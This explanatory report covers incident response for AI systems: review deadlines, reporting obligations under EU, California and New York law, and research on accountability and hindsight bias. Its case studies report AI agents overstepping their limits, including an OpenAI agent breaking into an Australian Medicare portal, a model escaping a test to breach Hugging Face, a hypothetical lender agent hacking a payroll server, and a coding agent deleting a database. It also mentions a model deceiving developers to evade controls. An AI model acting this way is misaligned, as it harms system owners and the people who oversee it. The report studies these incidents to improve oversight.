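The confirmation process also worked for several hours on 20 December. Traffic lights began to fail at about noon, and Waymo reports no notable trouble until about 5 p.m. Requests for confirmation then rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a response. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

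Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops rather than cars.

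According to the SFCTA, at least three of the stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge also made Waymo slower to answer the hotline that emergency crews use to report such problems.

Nobody outside Waymo can apply the queue formula here, because the company has not published how many requests there were or how long each took, and it declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car. But the formula's assumptions clearly failed, because the requests shared a cause and came together instead of at a constant rate. Waiting cars also added to the congestion, which may have led to more requests. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on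 the safety of driverless cars, who called the incident an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account that the cars could mostly handle dark junctions and that the wait for a human caused the trouble.

Waymo's main remedy is to mark areas that have a power cut, so that its cars request confirmation less often there. This is probably more reliable than hiring more remote workers, since a bigger power cut could overwhelm them too. But it also means fewer human checks, and Waymo has not reported how often its workers told a car to stay where it was. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the confirmations mostly added delay or often stopped cars from taking risks.

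The company has also added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Other organisations can do the same by putting a trigger on the review queue. The lender's four reviewers finish 16 alerts an hour, so once eight are waiting, the next one will miss a 30-minute limit. At that point the trigger should alert the incident lead to the backlog as a separate problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

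### When nobody answers

Every system with a review deadline has some default for what happens if the deadline passes and no human has decided. The system can continue, continue with restrictions, or stop. For example, a Waymo car that gets no answer stays where it is.

Suppose the lender's alert goes out at 8 p.m. on Friday and nobody responds until 9 a.m. on Monday, 61 hours later.

| Default | Wrongful refusals sent | Applicants who wait for an answer |
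|---|---|---|
| Continue | 610 | None |
| Restrict: hold all refusals, send approvals | None | 1,342 |
| Stop | None | 2,440 |

If the agent's approvals are sound, holding only its refusals does as much good as stopping it and makes 1,098 fewer people wait. Because the approvals may not be sound, the lender can hold refusals when the first deadline passes, then stop the agent if another two hours pass without an answer.

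Besanson insists that a system must refuse an action if nobody can review it in time. If it approved unanswered requests instead, the human check would disappear when reviewers were busiest. This is plainly right for a purchase order, because refusing it leaves the company as it was. But refusing a new action differs from halting one already under way, and confusing the two in a hospital can be fatal. If an AI system proposes a new dose of a sedative and no doctor responds, the pump should normally stay at the present dose, because switching it off would itself be a drastic treatment decision.

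Sometimes even an ordinary stop is dangerous. Imagine a hospital whose AI system ranks brain scans so radiologists see the urgent ones first. One night, an alert suggests that it may be ranking some bleeds as routine. If the fault is real, it will dangerously delay treatment for four patients that night. If the hospital switches the ranking off, radiologists will return to reading scans in order of arrival, which will delay treatment for three patients. The hospital could also keep the urgent rankings but have a doctor look briefly at every scan marked routine, which would take the doctor away from other work and delay treatment for one patient.

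Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real. Continuing delays 4*p* patients on average, stopping delays three, and the restriction delays one. Stopping is better than continuing only if *p* is above 75%, whereas the lender should stop its agent if *p* is above 20%. The restriction is better than continuing once *p* passes 25%, and it is always better than stopping, provided that it catches the missed bleeds. So where stopping is dangerous, the hospital needs a restriction designed and tested beforehand. It also needs a doctor who is free to carry it out, because a default won't work if it depends on the same overworked people who failed to answer the alert.

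A default to stop also creates work, so stopping a system may need as careful a plan as running it. After a 61-hour stop, the lender's staff would have 2,440 applications to deal with on Monday morning. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to the depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic.

### Deadlines and hasty decisions

One objection is that reviewers with a deadline will close cases just to meet it. By the queue formula, if the lender's three reviewers cut each review from 15 minutes to 12, the share of alerts that wait over half an hour falls from 26% to under 4%. Rushing is tempting because it improves the figures nearly as much as hiring a fourth reviewer, and a report on response times would not show any harm to the quality of the reviews.

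Speed is also easier to measure than quality. Gans and colleagues found that call centres tracked waiting times automatically, but judged whether a call had solved the customer's problem by listening to a random sample. They knew of no widely used formal system for managing how well calls solved problems. Pressure can also make judgement worse. Google warns that an engineer who gets the same alert for the fourth time in a week will be inclined to assume it has the same harmless cause as the previous three.

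The usual reply is to measure quality alongside speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking queue age and approvals per hour together with how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the system, and how many planted errors they catch. If the lender's response times improve while its reviewers catch fewer planted errors, it has gained speed by making worse decisions. Measuring both helps, but a reviewer with nine alerts waiting may still rush.

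A better reply is to change what counts as meeting the deadline. The lender's reviewers should have 30 minutes to make the system safe, and as long as they need to find out what went wrong. A reviewer who is still unsure when the time runs out should pause the agent, as OpenAI now expects of staff who cannot clear a severe alert, and doing so should count as meeting the deadline. Reviewers should need evidence to close a case as harmless but not to pause the agent, because otherwise the quickest way to clear the queue is to decide that nothing is wrong.

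Reviewers may then pause too readily, and every needless pause disrupts work. The lender can monitor this by recording how many pauses prove unnecessary, as long as it does not hold them against the people who ordered them. The queue creates a more awkward problem. If an agent pauses whenever its alert has waited 30 minutes, a desk with three reviewers will have two or three pauses an hour because nobody is free. With four reviewers there will be about one every six hours, and with five, about one every five days.

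Managers will dislike those pauses, and some will want to abolish the rule, but doing so would leave the shortage of reviewers in place. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes capping the load on human reviewers, warns that without a cap, overload turns into an "invisible collapse of review quality". Managers can at least see that an agent is paused and how many reviewers it would take to get it running again.

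## Deadlines owed to regulators and affected people

The lender can decide how long its own staff have to answer a warning, but the law sets some of the deadlines it owes to regulators and affected people. The deadline for reporting an incident to a regulator usually runs from when the organisation learns that something has gone wrong. The deadline for reviewing a contested decision runs from when the affected person asks for a review. The two duties are separate, so a company that reports 750 wrongful refusals to a regulator must still correct each one, and it may still have to report an incident after overturning a single refusal on appeal.

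### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

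The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also sets outer limits, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident. The limit is generally 15 days, but it is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of the law that harms people across several countries. The first report may be incomplete. Because the 15 days are a maximum, a provider that establishes the cause on day three and reports on day 14 is late.

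The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms on 26 September 2025, nearly eight weeks after the Act's deadline (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft treats discriminatory credit scoring as reportable. The lender's payslip fault is a harder case. It affected people paid through one payroll company, which is not discrimination unless, say, that company mainly serves employers of migrant workers. Being refused a loan may not be serious harm to property either. The provider might therefore have nothing to report under Article 73, even though 750 people were wrongly refused.

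Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026, did not postpone it, but did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The Omnibus also exempts most systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Article 73 therefore probably applies to almost no systems in December 2026. If the lender bought its agent this year, the provider may never have to report on it, though replacing the model inside the agent could count as a significant change.

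The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for such models. The same applies to systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems that banks provide themselves. A provider should work out before an incident which authority it must report to, or it could spend part of a two-day limit doing so.

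### The most capable models

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but it sets no number of days. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets specific deadlines in its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), counted from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. The deadlines for the first report match those in Article 73, with an additional five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the later stages as an update every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that.

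These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that has not signed the code must still comply with Article 55, but it can show in another way that it reported promptly.

It is less clear which incidents the duties cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out two gaps. First, no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing a recognised harm, and nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm from the hijacking. Second, Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. The Act exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports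 that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test and attacks a real system.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, which could matter because the case for a duty to report would have been weaker if both had been unreleased.

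The Commission does not yet seem satisfied with what it has received. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

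The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with its weights, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which has to meet the law's high threshold for casualties or damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Most of the Hugging Face breach does not fit easily into any of these categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use that breach to argue for stronger rules on sharing information.

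New York's RAISE Act will allow much less time when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours will start when a developer learns of the incident, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. The state's definition of an incident closely follows California's, so developers will have to report the same few incidents sooner.

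### One incident, several clocks

Suppose a large AI company built the lender's agent on its own model. While looking for a missing payslip, the agent breaks into a payroll company's server and copies thousands of salary records. The lender has to shut down its loan system for two days. Each of these rules has to be checked:

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Limit for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
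|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Lender | It becomes aware of the incident, then classifies it as major | 4 hours after classifying it, and 24 hours after becoming aware | In force |
| Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Whoever controls the salary records | They become aware of the data breach | 72 hours | In force |
| EU code of practice | AI company | It becomes aware that its model was involved | 5 days | Voluntary; the duty in Article 55 is in force |
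| Article 73 of the AI Act | AI company | It or, where applicable, the lender becomes aware | 15 days | Applies on paper, with almost no systems to cover |
| SB 53 | AI company | It discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | In force, but this incident is probably not covered |
| RAISE Act | AI company | It learns of the incident, or of facts that point to one | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027; probably not covered |

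The lender has the shortest deadline, although it may know the least about why the agent broke in. It may have to report before the AI company has worked out what happened, and different authorities could then receive conflicting accounts. The companies can reduce that risk by agreeing in their contract to share one record of the facts. If the theft puts the people in the records at high risk, the GDPR also requires whoever controls the records to tell those people without undue delay.

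Lawmakers have tried to limit duplicate reporting. Where other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on a provider, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The draft guidance covers the overlap with EU rules on cybersecurity, financial firms and critical infrastructure, as does Loring (2025). These measures save some paperwork, but providers still need someone who knows about all the rules.

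### When an organisation "becomes aware"

When a reporting deadline starts depends on whose knowledge counts as the organisation's. Suppose an engineer notices a serious incident on 1 March and the compliance department hears of it on 20 March. If the engineer's knowledge counts, a 15-day limit expired on 16 March, four days before compliance heard of the incident. If only the department's knowledge counts, the organisation has until 4 April, and an organisation that escalates incidents more slowly gets more time to report.

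Regulators have good reason to reject that second reading, because it would reward companies for not informing their compliance staff. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened. They allow a short investigation first, but expect the organisation to have procedures for detecting breaches and passing the information on. New York's wording is stricter, because the deadline can start running once the relevant facts are known, even if nobody has yet drawn the right conclusion from them.

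Article 73 also mentions the deployer's awareness, so if the payslip fault had been a serious incident, the provider's 15 days might already have been running while the analyst's message sat unread at the lender. The Act will require deployers to tell providers about serious incidents immediately, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a provider needs a contract clause that requires customers to report incidents, for example by calling within 24 hours.

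For the same reason, the law firm Latham & Watkins stresses the need for defined internal reporting roles. An officer responsible for reporting incidents cannot report them if engineers send their warnings only to other engineers.

The safest internal rule is to count every legal deadline from the first credible warning and to record who received the warning and when. The company may report some incidents a few days earlier than required, but it won't have to argue later about what an engineer understood.

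### Rights to a human review

Reporting deadlines protect people in general, while a right to review protects the person whom a particular decision has harmed. The rules differ in who can use them and how long they must wait:

| Rule | Who must act | What starts the clock | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps | The company receives a worker's request | 2 weeks | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
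| GDPR, Article 22 | An organisation that makes significant decisions about people by automated means alone | It receives the person's request | 1 month, or up to 3 for complex or numerous requests | In force since May 2018 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law that offer an appeal instead of an opt-out | The business receives the appeal | 45 days, or up to 90 with an extension | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |

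**Platform work.** The directive covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a company cannot avoid it by having a manager approve them. When the company restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply in writing.

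A second two-week limit is easier to miss. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of *making* it, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible. If an app wrongly suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but, read literally, the directive required a correction by 15 March. A company that takes the full two weeks to reply can therefore miss the deadline for correcting the mistake. Companies should review suspensions first, because suspended couriers cannot earn anything through the app while they wait.

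The directive binds a company only through national law. In a country that missed the 2 December deadline, a worker generally can't rely on Article 11 directly against a private company.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions when it needs them for a contract, when the law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 12 sets a one-month limit for responding to requests under several articles, including Article 22.

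The lender's agent refuses applicants without human involvement, so a refused applicant could use this right. Adding an underwriter who approves every refusal would not necessarily remove the right, because European data protection authorities say the human involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score.

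Under a rule from California's privacy agency, a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must generally let people either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rule doesn't require businesses to give reviewers the time and incentives they also need. The state's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many loan applications may fall outside the rule.

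All three rights work only if people use them. Most of the lender's 750 applicants could not have known that the agent had read their salary as zero, and many would have assumed that the refusal was correct. Once the lender knows the cause, it should correct every affected refusal without waiting for requests. It should also watch for successful appeals that share a cause, as it does for complaints, and report them to the incident lead. The incident lead must then check whether a reporting deadline has started.

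### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before the break-in, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

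Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, received the first notice.

| Australian date | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | |
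| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox | 35 and a half hours |
| 14 September | Its staff begin to check whether the weakness is real | 3 days, including a weekend |
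| 15 September | They confirm that it is | 1 day |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | About 4 days |

Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, US time. Counting from either date, about 92 days passed before the prime minister's office learned of the breach, including 83 before OpenAI sent its email.

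OpenAI apparently failed to detect the breach for about the first 54 of those 83 days, and found it only in a later review of billions of test and training runs. Services Australia's monitoring had also missed the intruder, and a government inquiry is examining why. OpenAI's security team had the incident on record by 12 August at the latest, but the company then failed to tell the server's owner for at least another 29 days. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the code of practice had applied, OpenAI would have had five days.

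OpenAI also chose a poor route for the notification. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address used by the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive could reach the prime minister by telephone, so the company could have found a better address.

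The remaining nine days were on the Australian side. A truly daily sweep should have found the email on 10 September, but nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. The checks then didn't start until after the weekend, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock. The longest gap, about four days, came after staff had confirmed the weakness, so fact-checking cannot explain it.

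The inbox's purpose may explain some of the earlier delay. People who write to such an address usually report a weakness that someone could exploit, so it makes sense to check that the weakness exists before alarming anyone. But OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited one, reading internal files and creating a small test file on the server. That admission of an intrusion into a government system was reason enough to tell senior officials on the first day, without waiting to reproduce the weakness.

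The delay seems to have done little damage this time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". But the way in required no password, and for nearly three months anyone else who found it could have used it. The government has since closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports the company's apology and its plan to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee.

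### Telling people early or checking first

Early notice matters most when the recipient can do something that the sender cannot. OpenAI could not repair the Medicare portal, and only Services Australia could search the server's logs for other intruders. Many organisations delete such logs after a few weeks or months, so a late notice can arrive after the evidence is gone.

Article 73 gives providers another reason to report early. A provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to experiment with a faulty agent should therefore report first. Before reporting, it can still stop the agent and keep a copy.

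There is also a serious case for checking the facts before sending notices. A review of billions of runs will find many odd events that are harmless. Suppose a company sends 100 notices, only five of which describe real intrusions, and the recipient's staff need three working days to examine each one. The staff will spend 285 working days on the 95 false alarms, and may well read the next notice less carefully. An early account can also be wrong, as Cruise's first statements to reporters were.

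Another argument for waiting is that news of a weakness can attract attackers before anyone has fixed it. That is a reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay telling the system's owner. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. To avoid this, the sender and recipient of a notice should agree in their first call on a date for the public announcement.

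Companies also have a self-interested reason to delay a report, since it can be used against them. Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A fixed legal deadline helps because a company's lawyers can no longer advise it to wait.

Most of the disagreement goes away if the first notice can be incomplete. Article 73 and the code of practice both allow this by letting the details follow later. By 12 August, OpenAI could probably have written three sentences saying which server its agent had entered, on what date, and that it was still investigating. If OpenAI had been wrong, Services Australia would have lost a few days of work, but a correct notice would have led to the security hole being closed about a month sooner.

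The sender should label each statement as confirmed or suspected, and should treat an email as delivered only once someone has acknowledged it. If nobody replies within a few hours, the sender should telephone, then try the next authority up. Organisations that expect such notices can help by publishing a separate contact for intrusions that have already happened, with someone on duty who may wake a senior official.

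## Why assignments made before an incident differ from those made after

Suppose two identical lenders, Ash and Birch, have agents that start misreading payslips on the same Friday evening. Each lender takes 75 hours to stop its agent and wrongly refuses 750 people. Each board then questions the manager it holds accountable and cuts her bonus by the same amount. The managers are also identical, and the only difference is that Ash made its manager the agent's accountable owner on Thursday, the day before the fault began, while Birch did so on Tuesday, the day after it ended.

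The applicants are no better off at Ash. If the manager did nothing with her day's notice and nobody called her, the earlier date made no difference to them. An advance assignment helps only if it changes what somebody does during the incident, or how the board judges people afterwards. What it could have changed at Ash depends on who knew about it:

| Who knew on Thursday | What Ash gained |
|---|---|
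| Only the board, which sealed her name in an envelope | Proof that the board did not choose her to suit the result |
| The manager as well | She could prepare, ask for weekend staff or refuse the job |
| Everyone who works with the agent | They could call her at once, and practise doing so |

A name in a register that nobody reads is worth little more than the sealed envelope, however early the date beside it.

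### Three meanings of "after"

Assigning responsibility "after" a failure can mean three things. Staff may improvise authority while the harm continues, as the imaginary lender's two department heads did for three hours on the Monday. A board may decide who was to blame once the harm is over. Or an organisation may reassign roles so that it handles the next failure better, as OpenAI began to do in August 2026.

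Reassigning roles after one incident is an advance assignment for the next. If a company rewrites its escalation path after an incident and handles another well the following year, that supports assigning roles early. Finding someone to blame, without reassigning roles, leaves the company no better prepared.

In a single decision on Tuesday, Birch held the manager accountable for the past weekend and put her in charge of the next one. Birch should decide these separately, because the manager may be the right person to own the agent from now on even if she could have done nothing about the 750 refusals.

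The argument for assigning roles in advance has four premises:

1. Harm continues while people find out who may decide.
2. People can prepare for, question or refuse a duty only if they know about it.
3. People who assign blame afterwards know how things turned out, and often have a stake in the answer.
4. An organisation can rehearse an assignment only if the assignment already exists.

If these claims are true, naming people before an incident makes some things possible that naming them afterward does not. The named people still might not do those things, and the benefits might not outweigh the drawbacks.

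### How much time a name saves

Suppose a failure does harm at a rate of *r* an hour. Staff need *d* hours to detect it, *s* hours to find someone who can decide and get a decision, and *a* hours to act. After *T* hours there is no harm left to prevent. Naming the right person in advance could then prevent at most

*r* × [min(*T*, *d* + *s* + *a*) − min(*T*, *d* + *a*)],

where min means the smaller of the two times.

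At the lender, *r* is ten wrongful refusals an hour and *s* is eight hours, with five spent waiting for the product manager and three in discussion. The harm has no natural end, so a known and reachable decision-maker could have prevented up to 80 refusals, about 11% of the total. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, *T* was nine seconds. Nobody could have detected the deletion and acted in that time, so the formula gives zero. Knight Capital lost over $10 million a minute, so even a short search for someone with authority was very expensive.

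The timing premise is therefore true, but it matters most when a failure lasts longer than people need to act and the search for authority takes up much of the delay. In a firm of six people who share an office, *s* may be a minute. At the lender, detection took 63 hours, and giving someone stop authority would have shortened that only if the person had asked beforehand who was watching the agent at weekends.

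A poor assignment can also waste time, and naming one person without a deputy can be worse than naming nobody. The analyst lost five hours because the agent's documentation named the product manager, who was on leave. If it had named nobody, the analyst might have gone straight to the head of lending.

### Accountability before and after a decision

Giving the manager notice lets her prepare, but it doesn't guarantee that she will. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) examines what people do when they expect to justify themselves. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and university tuition fees. Some participants were promised confidentiality. The others expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and either knew nothing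 about that person's views or believed the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

About half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the rest wrote them down afterwards. Two scorers rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the writer saw only one side of the issue, and a score of 3 means the writer recognised competing considerations without connecting them.

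| Whom participants expected to face | Average score, thoughts written before stating a position | Average score, thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had not yet taken a position and did not know what their listener wanted to hear seemed to anticipate objections. Once people had taken a position, having to defend it made their thinking simpler, and they seemed to look for reasons they were right.

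People who knew the listener's views could agree with them instead of thinking harder. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, participants who wrote their thoughts first averaged 5.49 when they expected a liberal listener, 4.37 when they expected a conservative, and 4.80 when they expected nobody. A manager who answers to the head of sales knows what the head of sales wants, and may do the same.

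All the participants who had to defend their views knew this before they stated a position, whereas Birch's manager learned of it later. The experiment therefore does not compare Ash with Birch. It more closely matches the case of a manager whom the lender names before the incident but after she has approved the agent. Because she has already committed herself, she may defend her approval when she should be looking for its weaknesses.

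Tetlock and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which people in charge of a failing policy were most likely to commit more resources to it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An accountable owner in that position might be slow to stop a faulty agent. The lender should therefore name the owner before anyone approves the agent, and give stop authority to someone who had no part in the approval.

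The benefit was modest. Even the best group averaged only 2.05 out of 7, and complex thinking is not always correct. The wider research is mixed. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces errors of judgement, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Hall (2015) cites the review as evidence that accountability can both reduce and amplify biases. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, and do not know what their audience thinks.

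*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a later review of 266 experiments, found that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide, but that these results do not always carry over to public administration. The most frequent effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. This is welcome when a manager is considering whether to approve an agent, but much less so during an incident in which the agent is refusing ten people an hour. Setting a trigger in advance avoids some of this conflict because the slow thinking happens before the incident.

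Two experiments used people closer to their ordinary work. The website of Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes one that gave professional regulators and students a task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability appeared to improve the regulators' recall and keep them from giving too much weight to what they had read last. But *Do the Right Thing* reports that in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. In a chapter on intelligence analysis for the National Academies, Tetlock and Mellers call accountability "no panacea" and recommend carefully controlled field trials.

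We don't need an experiment to support the rest of the second premise. On Thursday, Ash's manager could have refused to own an agent that nobody watched at weekends, whereas Birch's manager could only protest after the incident. But Ash's manager couldn't have hired weekend staff in one day, so blaming her for the lack of them would be nearly as unfair as blaming Birch's manager. Her accountability should depend on how much time she had and what she had the power to change.

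### Judging a decision when the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Participants read a short account of a real event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, followed by four possible outcomes. Some were not told which outcome had happened. The others were divided into four groups, and each group was told that a different outcome had happened, so three of the groups were given a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

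In one version of Fischhoff's experiment, participants who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and knowing the outcome raised the estimate in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It raised the estimated odds most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Boards that review AI incidents may therefore be especially prone to this effect, since the failures that surprise an organisation are often those it thought unlikely.

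Fischhoff then asked other participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others had known. Birch's directors might therefore sincerely believe that the manager should have seen the payslip fault coming, and telling them to ignore the outcome might not correct this.

The FORRT project, which keeps an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 paper's work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people, finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, a moderate size. Pinto's attempt failed in 2024, and so did *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, who had registered their plan beforehand. Both also examined symptoms of depression, so they may not be fully independent of each other. According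 to FORRT, Chen and colleagues also reproduced a related 1977 experiment with 608 people, finding an effect of 0.40. The bias is probably real, but the 10.8 points are not a reliable estimate of its size in a boardroom.

Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision's quality by its result. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, but their first experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of that experiment with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his doctor decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right).

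| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| The doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |

The decision and its risks were identical in every version. Failure lowered the doctor's rating more than the patient's, which suggests that people are harsher on someone who decides on another person's behalf, as a lender's manager does. Even the 44 participants who said the outcome should not affect their judgement rated the decision lower after a failure.

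Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants held the decision-maker slightly more responsible for a success than for a failure, averaging 6.0 and 5.5 out of 7. Aiyer and colleagues tested only one medical scenario, but in it a bad result made people think less of the decision without making them hold anyone more responsible for it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that boards judge decisions too harshly after a failure, but not the claim that they blame whoever was closest to the failure.

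That second claim depends on the board having a stake in the answer, which neither set of experiments tested. The evidence for it comes from cases, such as those Elish describes as moral crumple zones. Birch's directors may have refused to pay for weekend staff, which would give them a reason to blame someone else. Ash's directors would have the same reason, but they would have to explain why they were ignoring Thursday's assignment.

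A board always judges blame after the event, so naming the manager early does not protect her from hindsight. Early naming only limits the board's freedom to choose whom to question. Both lenders could do more by recording what the manager knew when she approved the agent and why she approved it. Raftari recommends recording human decisions at each stage of an agent's work, so that investigators can check who was accountable instead of inferring it later.

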